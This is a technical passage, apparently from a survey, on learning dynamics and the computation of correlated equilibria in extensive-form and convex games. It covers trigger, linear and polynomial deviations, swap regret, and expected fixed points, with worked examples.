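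Wan Huang and Bernhard von Stengel showed in 2008 that an approach of this kind finds an EFCE in time polynomial in the size of the tree, for any number of players and with chance moves. Jiang and Leyton-Brown's repair makes this result exact too. Every EFCE is also an EFCCE and an NFCCE. Finding an EFCE with the highest total payoff, however, can be NP-hard. Farina and colleagues say that ellipsoid-based algorithms don't scale beyond toy problems in practice, which is one reason to look for learning dynamics instead.

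### Learning without trigger regret

*No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Celli and Farina, 2020) gave the first uncoupled dynamics that converge to the set of EFCEs. Players minimise trigger regret, the Φ-regret for trigger deviations. Farina and colleagues then recast the method using Gordon and colleagues' reduction, which needs a regret minimiser over the deviations and a way to compute their fixed points.

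The set of deviations can be split by trigger, with a separate learner choosing a continuation strategy for each one. Each learner faces an ordinary external-regret problem on a smaller tree, which counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) can solve. CFR, a standard method for poker, places a simple learner at every information set and scores each action by what it would earn if the player had deliberately played to reach that point. One more learner chooses weights for the triggers, and the weighted average of the triggers' deviations is the proposal φₜ for the round. After the player plays xₜ, the learner for trigger a receives payoffs scaled by xₜ(a), much as in Blum and Mansour's algorithm.

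Splitting the problem by trigger adds little regret, because the total is at most the regret of the learner that chooses the weights plus the largest regret among the continuation learners. With payoffs between 0 and 1, total trigger regret after T rounds is at most 2n√T, where n is the number of entries in x. For the card game, this bound guarantees an average regret of 0.01 after about 400 million rounds. The earlier bound for swap regret, applied to 2⁵⁰ plans, would require about 4 × 10²⁰ rounds.

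The remaining step is the fixed point. A general linear program could find it, but there is a faster way that works down the tree from the root. Farina and colleagues' example uses three deviations on the small tree:

| Weight | Trigger | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 at A | 2, then 7 |
| 1/3 | 2 at A | 1, then 3 at B and 5 at C |
| 1/6 | 3 at B | 4 |

At A, half of the probability on action 1 moves to action 2, and a third of the probability on action 2 moves to action 1. At a fixed point the two amounts are equal, so x(1)/2 = x(2)/3, which gives x(1) = 2/5 and x(2) = 3/5.

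At D, actions 7 and 8 must share the 3/5 that arrives through action 2. Each loses a third of its probability to the second deviation. Action 7 gains x(1)/2 = 1/5 from the first deviation, while action 8 gains nothing. For gains to equal losses, x(7) must be 3/5 and x(8) must be 0.

Balancing gains and losses in the same way gives the values at B and C. Action 3 gains x(2)/3 = 1/5 and loses half of its probability to the first deviation and a sixth to the third, so x(3) = 3/10, which leaves x(4) = 1/10. At C, x(5) = 2/5 and x(6) = 0.

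The order works because a trigger at j changes the player's behaviour only at j and below, so steps lower in the tree cannot invalidate entries that the algorithm has already fixed. The algorithm computes the stationary distribution of one small Markov chain at each information set, and the rest of the computation takes time quadratic in the number of entries of x.

The player then draws a plan at random according to the fixed point. If everyone does this for T rounds, the history of play is, with high probability, an approximate EFCE with an error of order 1/√T. *Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2022) covers the coarse case, in which minimising regret against coarse trigger deviations leads to an EFCCE. The fixed points are simpler in this case because a coarse trigger fires whichever action the mediator recommends. The probability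 of leaving an action is therefore the same for every action, and each entry of x has an explicit formula.

### Resuming obedience

In an EFCE, a player who disobeys the mediator's advice once receives no more of it. A mediator could instead keep advising players after they disobey, as a navigation system still gives directions after the driver has skipped a turn. The mediator would then have to draw advice even for information sets that its earlier advice would have ruled out. This gives players new deviations, because they can depart from the advice for a while and then go back to obeying it.

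Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) formalised these possibilities as behavioural deviations in *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*. At each information set, the deviating player can follow the recommendation without looking at it first, choose an action without ever seeing the recommendation, or look at the recommendation and then choose. The player's later choices may depend on the recommendations seen so far, which form the player's memory.

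Memory makes the full set hard to compute with, because a player who has already made d moves, with n actions at each information set, can have about nᵈ different memories. Morrill and colleagues therefore defined partial sequence deviations, which have at most three phases. The player obeys the recommendations, then ignores them, and then obeys again until the end. The strongest type, the twice informed partial sequence (TIPS) deviation, lets the player see one recommendation when the departure starts and another when it ends. Weaker types let the player see only the first (causal), only the second (counterfactual) or neither (blind).

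The table applies Morrill and colleagues' formulas, which keep only the dominant terms, to a player with 1,000 information sets, three actions at each and up to 20 earlier moves.

| Deviations | Memories per information set | Number of deviations |
|---|---|---|
| **Behavioural, along one path** | 3.5 billion | 3 × 10¹³ |
| **TIPS** | 60 | 540,000 |
| **Causal or counterfactual partial sequence** | 60 or 20 | 180,000 |
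| **Blind partial sequence** | 20 | 60,000 |
| **Trigger** | 20 | about 10⁴⁸⁰ |

The computation needed for learning depends mainly on the middle column. Morrill and colleagues' algorithm, extensive-form regret minimisation (EFR), extends CFR by tracking regret separately for each memory state. At each information set, it weights each round by the probability that a deviating player would have arrived there with that memory. All four partial sequence types and trigger deviations are tractable. The full behavioural set is practical only in shallow trees.

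The original 2021 version of the paper claimed that partial sequence deviations are always at least as demanding as trigger deviations. Revan MacQueen gave a counterexample in 2022, and the corrected version adds a condition. To see the problem in the small tree, suppose action 2 gives Player 1 a payoff of 3 whatever happens at D. After action 1, Player 2's move leads to B or C with equal probability, and there actions 3 and 5 pay 4 while actions 4 and 6 pay 0. The mediator recommends 2 at A, 4 at B and 6 at C.

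A partial sequence deviation changes play along only one path. Choosing 1 and then correcting the move at B gives 4 half of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 2, which is less than 3. Correcting only C is no better. But a player who ignores the mediator and plays 1, 3 and 5 gets 4. So the recommendations are not even an NFCCE, although no partial sequence deviation is profitable.

The corrected theorem therefore requires observable sequential rationality, which means that no deviation is profitable when evaluated from any information set, including those that a player reaches only by disobeying. The advice to play 4 at B violates this condition. EFR guarantees this stronger property in the limit, so its play still converges to an EFCE with causal partial sequence deviations or TIPS deviations.

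In Morrill and colleagues' experiments on benchmark games, learners that minimized regret against stronger sets of deviations usually earned more. In the games where EFR could run with both TIPS and the full behavioural set, TIPS often did almost as well.

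## Linear deviations

Trigger deviations are linear in the sequence form, but they are only some of the linear maps from a strategy set X to itself. Linear-swap regret is the Φ-regret when Φ contains every map φ(x) = Mx + b from X to itself. The corresponding equilibrium is the LCE.

In Gordon and colleagues' reduction, finding a fixed point of a linear map is the easy task, since on a polytope it is a linear program. Minimising external regret over Φ is harder, because the learner has to optimise over pairs (M, b) such that Mx + b lies in X for every x in X.

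If X has few corners, we can verify that φ(x) = Mx + b maps X into itself by checking each corner, since a linear map that sends every corner into X sends every other point of X there too. If X is instead defined by few inequalities, we can check each one by solving a linear program for the point x in X where φ(x) comes closest to violating it. Fifty binary decisions give a cube with 2⁵⁰ corners but only 100 inequalities. On the cube, coordinate i of φ(x) is largest when x selects the positive entries in row i of M and smallest when x selects the negative ones. So φ is a self-map if, in every row, bᵢ plus the sum of the positive entries is at most 1 and bᵢ plus the sum of the negative entries is at least 0.

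### Describing the self-maps of a game tree

Farina and Pipis (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games*, found an explicit description of the linear deviations for game trees. In the earlier card game, a plan chooses one of two actions for each of 50 cards, so a strategy x has 100 entries and the matrix M has 100 columns, one for each entry. M sends a plan to the sum of 50 columns, one per card, and each of the 2⁵⁰ possible sums must be a valid strategy.

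Let Px = p be the equations that define valid strategies. If a plan changes its action for one card, the sum changes by the difference between that card's two columns. Both sums must satisfy the equations, so P times the first column equals P times the second. For card j, this common vector is denoted bⱼ, and the fifty vectors bⱼ must add up to p. Conversely, if the columns meet these conditions and have no negative entries, every sum is a valid strategy. These conditions give 5,050 linear equations, which replace 2⁵⁰ checks.

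Farina and Pipis proved by induction up the tree that the same idea works in general. Columns for actions that lead to further decisions can be set to zero, because the entries further down determine the entries for those actions. The vectors bⱼ must add up correctly at each branching. The number of constraints grows with the square of n, the number of sequences.

A learner can then run gradient descent on M, updating it after each payoff vector, projecting the result back onto this polytope, and playing a fixed point of the new map. Its total linear-swap regret is of order n²√T, and each round takes polynomial time. In Farina and Pipis's experiment, this learner reduced both its trigger regret and its linear-swap regret, while a learner that minimised only trigger regret had erratic linear-swap regret that showed no sign of vanishing. Farina and Pipis also found, by computer search, a game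 with an LCE that is not a correlated equilibrium.

### What the player may ask the mediator

The algebraic definition doesn't explain what linear deviations mean for a player. Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2023), in *Mediator Interpretation and Faster Learning Algorithms for Linear Correlated Equilibria*, gave an answer for game trees. The mediator draws a complete plan, and the player can ask questions about it during play. Different rules for asking produce different sets of deviations:

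| Deviations | What the player may ask | When |
|---|---|---|
| **Constant** | nothing | – |
| **Trigger** | the recommendation at the current decision point | on arriving there |
| **Communication** | one question per decision point, following one path | before acting there |
| **Linear** | any number of questions, following one path | at any time |
| **Swap** | the whole plan | before play |

Each question after the first must be about a decision point that comes directly after the action in the previous answer, so the questions follow one path. This path need not be the one the player is actually on. In the card game, the player may ask what the plan recommends for one card, even one they don't hold. In the earlier signalling game, the bad student asks for the good student's signal.

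These deviations are linear because the chain of answers leading to an action a occurs exactly when x(a) = 1. The probability that the player makes a given move is therefore a sum of entries of x, with weights the player chooses. A player who could ask about two cards could react to a combination of answers, which would introduce products of entries. Zhang and colleagues proved the converse, that every linear self-map comes from some way of asking questions.

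One example shows why it matters when the player can question the mediator. Chance sends the player to A, B or C. At C, the player can stop or go on, and going on leads by chance to D or E, where the player must guess a hidden move. A wrong guess loses far more than a right one gains. The mediator's plan recommends stopping at C, but its recommendation at A reveals the right guess at D, and its recommendation at B reveals the right guess at E. Under communication deviations, the player has to use the first question at C, before knowing whether D or E will come up. Under linear deviations, the player can go on, see which one comes up, and then ask for the recommendation at A or B. The player can therefore profit from a linear deviation but not from a communication deviation.

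The rules for asking questions form a decision problem with one state for each pair of a position in the game and a position in the mediator's plan, so CFR applies to linear deviations. The regret bound stays the same, but the time per round drops from about d^10 to about d^2.37, where d is the number of sequences. Finding the fixed point takes most of this time. In a three-player version of Leduc poker, a small benchmark game, the new algorithm took 2.1 seconds to reach the accuracy that Farina and Pipis's algorithm reached in six hours.

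In a game tree, every corner of the set of linear self-maps sends plans to plans, so questions about a single plan are enough. This does not hold for all polytopes. For example, in a trapezoid ABCD whose base AB is twice as long as CD, the linear map that sends A to D, D to A and B to C is a corner of the set of self-maps, but it sends C to a point a quarter of the way from A to B.

### Exact linear correlated equilibria

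Farina and Pipis's learner only approaches an LCE. They left open whether an algorithm could compute one exactly in polynomial time, and *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* gives an algorithm that does. The algorithm treats the problem as a zero-sum game between two fictitious players. The Correlator picks a distribution over strategy profiles, and the Deviator picks one linear map for each real player and receives the sum of the players' gains from deviating. A distribution is an LCE if no choice of maps gives the Deviator a positive payoff.

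In the card game, the Correlator has 2¹⁰⁰ pure profiles to choose from, while the Deviator chooses only 20,000 coefficients. Finding the Correlator's best reply to given maps can be NP-hard, but the ellipsoid method against hope needs only a reply that avoids a loss. The Correlator can avoid a loss by having each real player independently play a fixed point of their own map, because the maps then change nothing and the total gain is zero.

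The method works for any game with polytope strategy sets if the deviations are linear, an algorithm can separate invalid maps from valid ones, and expected payoffs under independent play are easy to compute. For game trees, Farina and Pipis's constraints can be used to separate the maps. The result is theoretical because the bound on the number of ellipsoid steps grows with the seventh power of the number of coefficients. For the card game, the bound is more than 10³⁰ steps.

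### When nobody can recognise a self-map

A ball cannot be described by a finite list of corners or linear inequalities, and some useful polytopes, such as the one whose corners are the spanning trees of a network, have too many of both to list. An algorithm may then have access to X only through an oracle, a subroutine that answers whether a given point lies in X. Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games* that, with only such an oracle, deciding whether a linear map is a self-map can take a number of queries exponential in d.

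The argument compares a ball with the same ball missing a small cap in an unknown direction. The map x ↦ −x sends the full ball to itself, but on the cut ball it sends some points into the missing cap. An algorithm can distinguish the two sets only by querying a point inside the cap, and a ball has room for exponentially many caps that don't overlap. Therefore no efficient algorithm can even calculate the linear-swap regret of a given history of play, because doing so requires optimising over all linear self-maps.

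But a learner can still keep this regret low. The reduction never uses the fact that φₜ is a self-map, only that φₜ has a fixed point in X, and this is easy to test by minimising the distance between φ(x) and x over X. Daskalakis and colleagues built a semi-separation oracle on this test. Given any linear map, it does one of two things:

1. If the smallest distance is zero, it returns the fixed point.
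2. Otherwise it takes the closest point x* and the direction u = φ(x*) − x*, and finds the point z of X that lies farthest in direction u. A self-map can't move z any farther in that direction, so every self-map ψ satisfies u · ψ(z) ≤ u · z. The given map violates this inequality, and the oracle returns it as a cut.

On the unit square, take φ(x) = (0.5x₁ + 0.8, 0.5x₂). The distance between x and φ(x) is smallest at (1, 0), which φ sends to (1.3, 0), so u points to the right. The oracle returns the cut requiring the first coordinate of ψ(1, 0) to be at most 1. The map (2x₁, x₂) also sends some points outside the square, but it has the fixed point (0, 0), so the oracle returns that point without detecting the violation. This does no harm, because the learner can play (0, 0).

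The set of all linear maps with a fixed point in X isn't convex, although it would be a simpler choice for Φ. On the interval from 0 to 1, the map 2x fixes 0 and the map 3 − 2x fixes 1, but their average is the constant 1.5, which has no fixed point in the interval. If the utility of playing x is x in every round, the learner's regret for not playing 1.5 grows by at least 0.5 per round.

The learner instead runs gradient descent over a shell, a convex set of maps that contains all the self-maps and is defined by the cuts found so far. After each gradient step, it searches the shell for a map that has a fixed point and is as close as possible to the new position, adding cuts when candidate maps have no fixed point. The shell can change every round without weakening the regret bound, because every shell contains all the self-maps and projecting onto a convex set never increases the distance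 to a point inside it. The total linear-swap regret is of order d⁴√T.

The same oracle works in the ellipsoid against hope algorithm. At each step, the algorithm applies the oracle to every player's map. If the oracle returns a cut for any map, the algorithm uses it. If it returns a fixed point for every map, the total gain is zero when the players play these points independently, as before. The resulting distribution is safe against every combination of maps in the final shell, which includes all the true deviations. The computation takes time polynomial in log(1/ε), but the equilibrium is not exact, because finitely many replies can't perfectly cover a general convex set.

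Hazan and Kale had shown that a learner must compute fixed points of the deviations in Φ, but nobody knew whether it must also be able to tell whether a given map belongs to Φ. The result for linear maps on general convex sets shows that it doesn't.

### Learners that an opponent cannot exploit

Minimising swap regret is useful for converging to equilibrium, and also for protecting the learner against an opponent who knows its algorithm and plans ahead. Such an opponent can always repeat one mixed strategy and wait for the learner to settle on a best response. This earns the opponent at most their Stackelberg value per round. A learner is non-manipulable if no opponent can earn noticeably more than this value in the long run by varying their play.

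Low external regret doesn't stop an opponent from earning more than the Stackelberg value. Suppose the learner has actions A, B and C and gets 1 for matching the opponent's action. The opponent gets 1 when one player plays A and the other plays B, and 0 otherwise. If the opponent repeats a fixed mixture and the learner best responds, the opponent does best by playing A and B equally often, which earns the Stackelberg value of 1/2 per round. Now suppose play cycles through three rounds, with the opponent playing C, B, A and the learner playing C, A, B. The learner's external regret is zero, as in the earlier example with the same pattern, but the opponent earns 2/3 per round. This can't happen if the learner has no swap regret. Each action the learner plays must then be a best response to the opponent's average play in the rounds where the learner uses that action, so the opponent averages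 at most the Stackelberg value over those rounds.

Standard learning algorithms have this weakness too. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, recount a 2018 result on repeated auctions, in which a seller can extract the entire surplus from a bidder who uses one of them. In normal-form games, a learner is non-manipulable exactly when its average swap regret goes to zero. On other strategy sets, it is not obvious which version of swap regret should take its place, because a point can be an average of corners in many ways. There are several candidates, here from weakest to strongest:

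| Version of swap regret | How it treats mixed strategies | Efficient learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | linear maps act on them directly | yes |
| **Profile** | rewrites the average play of both players in the learner's favour | yes |
| **Polytope** | splits each round's strategy into corners in the learner's favour | none known in March 2025 |
| **Normal-form** | the learner fixes the split into corners when playing | none at high accuracy |

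In 2022, Yishay Mansour and colleagues showed that in games with private information, low linear-swap regret is necessary for non-manipulability and low polytope swap regret is sufficient. The date in the third row comes from Zhang and colleagues.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues introduced profile swap regret to close this gap in two-player games with polytope strategy sets. Each round gives a table of the products of every entry of the learner's strategy xₜ with every entry of the opponent's strategy yₜ. Both players' payoffs are linear in each strategy, so the average of these tables over all rounds determines what both players earned. Usually many other histories, with different strategy pairs and frequencies, would produce the same average table. For each history, one can calculate how much the learner would have gained by playing a best response to every opponent strategy in it. Profile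 swap regret is the smallest such gain over all histories that produce the table.

If profile swap regret is zero, the table could have come from a learner who always played a best response. The opponent's payoff is then an average of payoffs against best responses, so it can't exceed the Stackelberg value. The tables with zero profile swap regret form a convex set. Conversely, then, if an opponent can force a table outside this set, some linear function is larger at that table than anywhere in the set. An opponent with this function as their payoff would earn more than the Stackelberg value. Low profile swap regret is therefore necessary and sufficient to prevent an opponent from earning more than the Stackelberg value.

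Calculating the profile swap regret of a given history is NP-hard, even in games where the only complication is private information. A learner can still use semi-separation to keep this regret at order √T in polynomial time, which limits an opponent's total gain over the Stackelberg value to order √(dT) across all T rounds. This requires observing the opponent's strategies. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that, for a learner who sees only their own payoff vectors, low polytope swap regret is the exact condition for such a guarantee.

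If both players keep their profile swap regret low, play can approach outcomes that no mediator could bring about. For each player, there is a possible mediator who produces the average table and whose advice that player would be willing to follow. But the two mediators may give incompatible advice, and a single mediator that works for both players may not exist. In normal-form games, the outcomes that play can approach this way are the same as those a mediator could bring about.

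### A simpler algorithm and a matching lower bound

*Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that limits linear-swap and profile swap regret at the same time, without searching for self-maps. The algorithm adapts a method that Andrey Bernstein and Nahum Shimkin published in 2015.

For each round, record the payoff vector vₜ and the table of products of the entries of vₜ and xₜ. Call a record ideal if xₜ is a best response to vₜ. No self-map gains anything on an ideal record, since φ(xₜ) also lies in X and can't beat the best response. The learner therefore only has to keep its average record close to an average of ideal ones. It maintains a running total U of the differences between its actual records and ideal ones that it chooses, and each round goes as follows:

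1. The learner solves a zero-sum game in which it picks x and an imaginary opponent picks v. The learner wants the dot product of U with the resulting record to be small, and the opponent wants it to be large.
2. The learner plays its optimal strategy xₜ.
3. It takes the opponent's optimal vector v* and forms the ideal record that pairs v* with a best response to it.
4. It observes the real payoff vector vₜ and adds the actual record minus the ideal one to U.

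Because xₜ is optimal, the dot product of U with the actual record is at most the value of the game, whatever vₜ is. Because v* is optimal, the dot product of U with the ideal record is at least that value. The difference added to U therefore has a dot product with U of at most zero. By Pythagoras's theorem, the length of U then grows no faster than √T, so the average record is within order 1/√T of an average of ideal records.

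With a suitable change of coordinates, the total linear-swap regret is of order d√T. The table compares the bounds for d = 100 and an average regret of 0.01, ignoring constants. The papers scale payoffs differently, so the comparison is rough.

| Strategy set and algorithm | Total linear-swap regret | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Simplex, Blum and Mansour** | √(Td log d) | 4.6 million |
| **Game tree, Farina and Pipis** | d²√T | 10¹² |
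| **Any convex set, Daskalakis and colleagues** | d⁴√T | 10²⁰ |
| **Any convex set, Anagnostides and colleagues** | d√T | 10⁸ |

The change of coordinates uses the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set formed by X and its mirror image. An algorithm can compute this ellipsoid efficiently for a polytope given by a list of inequalities, but not for a set known only through an oracle. The computation happens once, before play begins, and Anagnostides and colleagues do not count it in the running time. It remains open whether an efficient method can reach d√T without this computation.

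They also proved that no algorithm can improve on d√T for all convex sets. In their construction, a strategy has two parts, and the environment keeps changing which corner gives the highest reward in the first part. A learner that doesn't follow these changes has high regret in that part. A learner that does follow them moves among many corners, and it would have gained by applying a linear map, chosen in hindsight, that sets a different second part for each corner. So linear-swap regret is harder to minimise on general sets than on the simplex, by a factor of about √(d/log d). The proof requires T to be at least of order d⁴, and Anagnostides and colleagues suggest that better bounds may be possible for smaller T.

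## Polynomial and other low-dimensional deviations

When a player has several binary decisions, a linear deviation can react to each recommended bit separately but not to a combination of bits. Suppose the mediator recommends a uniformly random pair of bits (x₁, x₂). At each of the two decisions, playing 1 pays +1 if the recommended bits differ and −1 if they agree, while playing 0 pays nothing. The action of a second player with a constant payoff could determine this sign, with the mediator matching that player's recommendation to the bits.

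| Recommended pair | Value of playing 1 | Payoff from obeying | Payoff if (1, 1) becomes (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(0, 0)** | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **(1, 0)** | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| **(0, 1)** | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| **(1, 1)** | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| **Average** | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Under a linear deviation, the probability of playing 1 at a decision has the form a + bx₁ + cx₂. The value of playing 1 averages zero over all four pairs, over the two pairs with x₁ = 1, and over the two pairs with x₂ = 1. Every linear deviation therefore earns 0, the same as obeying, and the recommendations form an LCE. But the quadratic map

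φ(x) = (x₁ − x₁x₂, x₂ − x₁x₂)

turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), leaves the other pairs alone and gains 1/2. Playing 1 with probability x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ at both decisions gains 1, the most that any deviation can.

The same construction separates every degree from the next. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave a player r random bits and made the best action at the first decision depend on whether the number of 1s is even or odd. The player cannot gain by using a polynomial of degree below r, because this parity is independent of any r − 1 of the bits, but can gain by using one of degree r, which can compute the parity.

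### The dimension of a deviation set

The map φ is not linear in x, but it is linear in the longer list m(x) = (1, x₁, x₂, x₁x₂). To compute φ(x), multiply this list by the matrix K:

| | 1 | x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First decision** | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Second decision** | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Zhang and colleagues made this the basis of a general theory in 2025. They fix a feature map m, which turns each strategy into a list of numbers, and let Φ contain every function φ(x) = K m(x) that maps the strategy set X into itself. The dimension k of this set is the number of entries in K. Taking m(x) = (1, x) gives the linear deviations, and taking all products of up to ℓ coordinates gives the polynomials of degree ℓ, for which k = d^O(ℓ). For a player with fifty binary decisions, products of distinct coordinates are enough, since a bit equals its own square:

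| Deviations | Dimension k |
|---|---|
| **Constant** | 50 |
| **Linear** | 2,550 |
| **Degree 2** | 63,800 |
| **Degree 3** | 1.04 million |
| **Degree 5** | 118 million |
| **All swaps (degree 50)** | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ |

Features need not be products. For example, one could add a feature that equals 1 when the mediator recommends "yes" at more than half of the decisions. This adds only 50 entries to K, although expressing the feature as a polynomial would require a very high degree. The theory requires little of m beyond being easy to compute and not taking very large values.

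Finding fixed points and minimising regret over Φ, the two tasks in Gordon and colleagues' reduction, become harder once deviations are nonlinear. For regret minimisation, even checking whether a matrix K represents a deviation in Φ is difficult. Deciding whether a given quadratic map sends every corner of a cube into the cube is coNP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply P = NP.

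### Fixed points in expectation

Fixed points of linear maps can be found efficiently, but Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that finding one is PPAD-hard even for quadratic maps on the cube. The proof starts from circuits with feedback loops, in which a gate's output can affect its own input. Each coordinate of x stores the value of one gate, and φ recomputes every gate from its inputs. A fixed point is then a set of values consistent with all the gates, and finding one is a standard PPAD-hard problem. By Hazan and Kale's equivalence, a learner that plays a single point of the cube in each round cannot efficiently keep its regret low, even against quadratic deviations, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently.

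A discontinuous deviation may have no fixed point. On the interval from 0 to 1, let φ send every point below 1/2 to 1 and every other point to 0. Then φ moves every point by at least 1/2, so it has no fixed point, not even an approximate one.

But suppose the learner plays 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. Applying φ swaps the two outcomes and leaves the average at 1/2, so this distribution is an expected fixed point of φ.

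The reduction needs only an expected fixed point. Payoffs are linear, so if x and φₜ(x) have the same mean, they have the same expected payoff, and the rest of the earlier argument is unchanged. If the means differ by ε, the average regret rises by at most about ε.

An approximate expected fixed point is easy to find by iteration. Start from any point x₁, apply φ repeatedly to get x₂ = φ(x₁), x₃ = φ(x₂) and so on, and let μ choose uniformly among the first L points. Then

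E[φ(x) − x] = (1/L) · [(x₂ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂) + … + (x_{L+1} − x_L)] = (x_{L+1} − x₁)/L.

The terms in between cancel and both remaining points lie in X, so the error is at most the diameter of X divided by L. If the diameter is 1, then 1/ε steps give an error of at most ε. For the map on the interval, starting at 0.3 gives the sequence 0.3, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Over the first ten points, the mean of x is 0.53 and the mean of φ(x) is 0.5.

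In a game tree, φ may be defined only on pure strategies and take mixed strategies as values. Substituting a mixed strategy into a polynomial can produce a vector that is not a valid strategy. The 2024 algorithm therefore writes each point of the sequence as an average of pure strategies, applies φ to each pure strategy and averages the results. The sum still cancels as before.

The trick also speeds up the older algorithm for normal-form games. Blum and Mansour's learner finds the stationary distribution of a Markov chain on N actions in every round, which takes about N³ steps with ordinary linear algebra. Applying the chain to a distribution 1/ε times and averaging the results takes about N²/ε steps. With 10,000 actions and ε = 0.05, the second method takes two billion steps instead of a trillion. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this gave the fastest known algorithm for computing correlated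 equilibria at moderate accuracy, with ε roughly between 1/√N and 1/log N.

### Questions to several mediators

The remaining task is to construct a regret minimiser over Φ. The 2024 paper starts with binary decisions and defines deviations by how many questions a player may ask about the recommended plan. Before choosing an action at each decision, the player may ask for up to r recommended bits, one at a time, and each question may depend on the earlier answers. Allowing no questions gives the constant deviations, allowing one gives the linear deviations, and allowing as many questions as there are decisions gives all swaps.

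The quadratic map in the two-bit example takes two questions. For the first decision, the player asks for x₁ and plays 0 if the answer is 0. Otherwise the player asks for x₂ and plays 1 − x₂.

A rule for what to ask and how to use the answers is a strategy in a sequential decision problem with d^O(r) states. Payoffs are linear in that strategy, so CFR can minimise regret over all such rules. Combining CFR with expected fixed points gives a learner whose average regret falls below ε after d^O(r)/ε² rounds.

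The paper handles polynomials with a 2004 theorem by Gatis Midrijanis, which shows that any polynomial of degree ℓ that takes only the values 0 and 1 on the corners of a cube can be computed by a decision tree that asks at most 2ℓ³ questions (16 for a quadratic). The number of rounds needed for degree ℓ is therefore d^O(ℓ³)/ε². The theorem does not cover polynomials that send pure strategies to mixed ones. A computer search found a quadratic in four bits, with values between 0 and 1, that is not an average of quadratics with values 0 and 1.

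In game trees, the questions to one mediator must follow a single path through the plan. The 2024 paper lets the player question several mediators separately, all holding the same plan. It calls the resulting deviations k-mediator deviations. With r mediators, they are polynomials of degree r, because a rule that combines the answers of r mediators depends on a product of r entries of x. In the earlier card game, a player with two mediators can react to the recommendations for two cards together. The algorithm still needs d^O(r)/ε² rounds, whatever the shape of the tree.

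Converting polynomials into mediators greatly increases the number of rounds. Midrijanis's theorem requires a function that is 0 or 1 on the whole cube, but a polynomial on the plans of a game tree may be 0 or 1 on every valid plan and take other values elsewhere. If a player chooses one of four actions, for example, x₁ + x₂ is 0 or 1 for every valid choice but 2 at (1, 1, 0, 0). Zhang and colleagues extend the polynomial to the whole cube by first turning any list of bits into a valid plan, which multiplies the degree by up to the depth h of the tree. Their argument then needs on the order of (ℓh)³ mediators, so the number of rounds is d^O((ℓh)³)/ε².

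For games in which each player receives private information and moves once, the depth h is constant and the bound is polynomial for any fixed degree. But for a quadratic and a tree of depth 10, (ℓh)³ is 8,000, and in a lopsided tree whose depth is close to its size, the bound is not useful. The authors suspected that the dependence on depth was unnecessary.

Their paper also shows that the strength of these equilibria depends on the mediator sending the recommended strategy itself rather than an encoding of it. In the two-bit example, the mediator could replace each recommended bit with two random bits whose sum is odd if the recommended bit is 1 and even if it is 0. The player then receives four bits, each uninformative on its own. A player who can combine only two of them learns at most one of the original bits, and so can do no more than with a linear deviation. No quadratic deviation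 is profitable under this encoding, but some are when the mediator sends the recommendations openly. The same method works for any LCE and any degree when all decisions are binary. Full correlated equilibrium and LCE don't depend on the encoding in this way, because composing two swaps gives a swap and composing two linear maps gives a linear map, whereas composing two quadratics can give a polynomial of degree four.

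### The nested ellipsoid algorithm

Iterating φ takes on the order of 1/ε steps. This is fast enough for a learner, who needs about 1/ε² rounds anyway, but too slow for computing an equilibrium to high precision. Zhang and colleagues (2025) find an expected fixed point in time polynomial in d and log(1/ε) by running the ellipsoid against hope algorithm on a problem with only d unknowns.

The unknowns form a direction y, a vector with entries between −1 and 1. If every x in X satisfied

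y · (φ(x) − x) ≤ −ε,

then φ would push every strategy backwards along y, and no distribution could be an expected fixed point. No such y exists. Let x* be the point of X where y · x is smallest. Since φ(x*) also lies in X, y · φ(x*) can't be smaller still, so the inequality fails at x*. The ellipsoid method uses this failure as its cut. When the ellipsoid has become small enough, some weighted average of the points x* rules out every direction, and the same weights make these points an approximate expected fixed point.

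For the map on the interval, the method starts with y = 0. Every point is then a minimiser, so the method can take x* = 0. There φ(x*) − x* = 1, so the cut leaves only negative values of y. For any negative y, the minimiser is x* = 1, where φ(x*) − x* = −1, and this second cut rules out all the negative values. Weighting 0 and 1 equally gives the fair coin toss. The method does not use continuity, and the paper proves that every function from X to itself has an exact expected fixed point.

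If K m(x) is not a self-map, the search may reach a point x* for which K m(x*) lies outside X. No valid deviation sends a point outside X, so x* gives a cut that removes K. This procedure is a semi-separation oracle like the one described for linear maps, and it works for any function.

To compute a Φ-equilibrium, an outer ellipsoid method searches for one profitable deviation per player, with all the entries of K₁, …, Kₙ as its unknowns. Each step has three parts:

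1. For every player i, the algorithm runs the inner ellipsoid method on φᵢ(x) = Kᵢ mᵢ(x).
2. If φᵢ sends some strategy outside Xᵢ for any player i, the algorithm uses that strategy to cut away the current matrices.
3. Otherwise it has an expected fixed point μᵢ for every player. It lets the players draw their strategies independently from these distributions and uses the result as a cut.

The third part works because the total gain from the deviations is then close to zero. Player i's payoff is gᵢ · xᵢ, where gᵢ depends only on the other players' strategies. Since those strategies are independent of xᵢ, the expected gain is E[gᵢ] · E[φᵢ(xᵢ) − xᵢ], and the second factor is almost zero. With correlated draws, the expectation would not split. A player could then gain from φᵢ even if it left the mean of xᵢ unchanged, because the change φᵢ(xᵢ) − xᵢ could be correlated with gᵢ.

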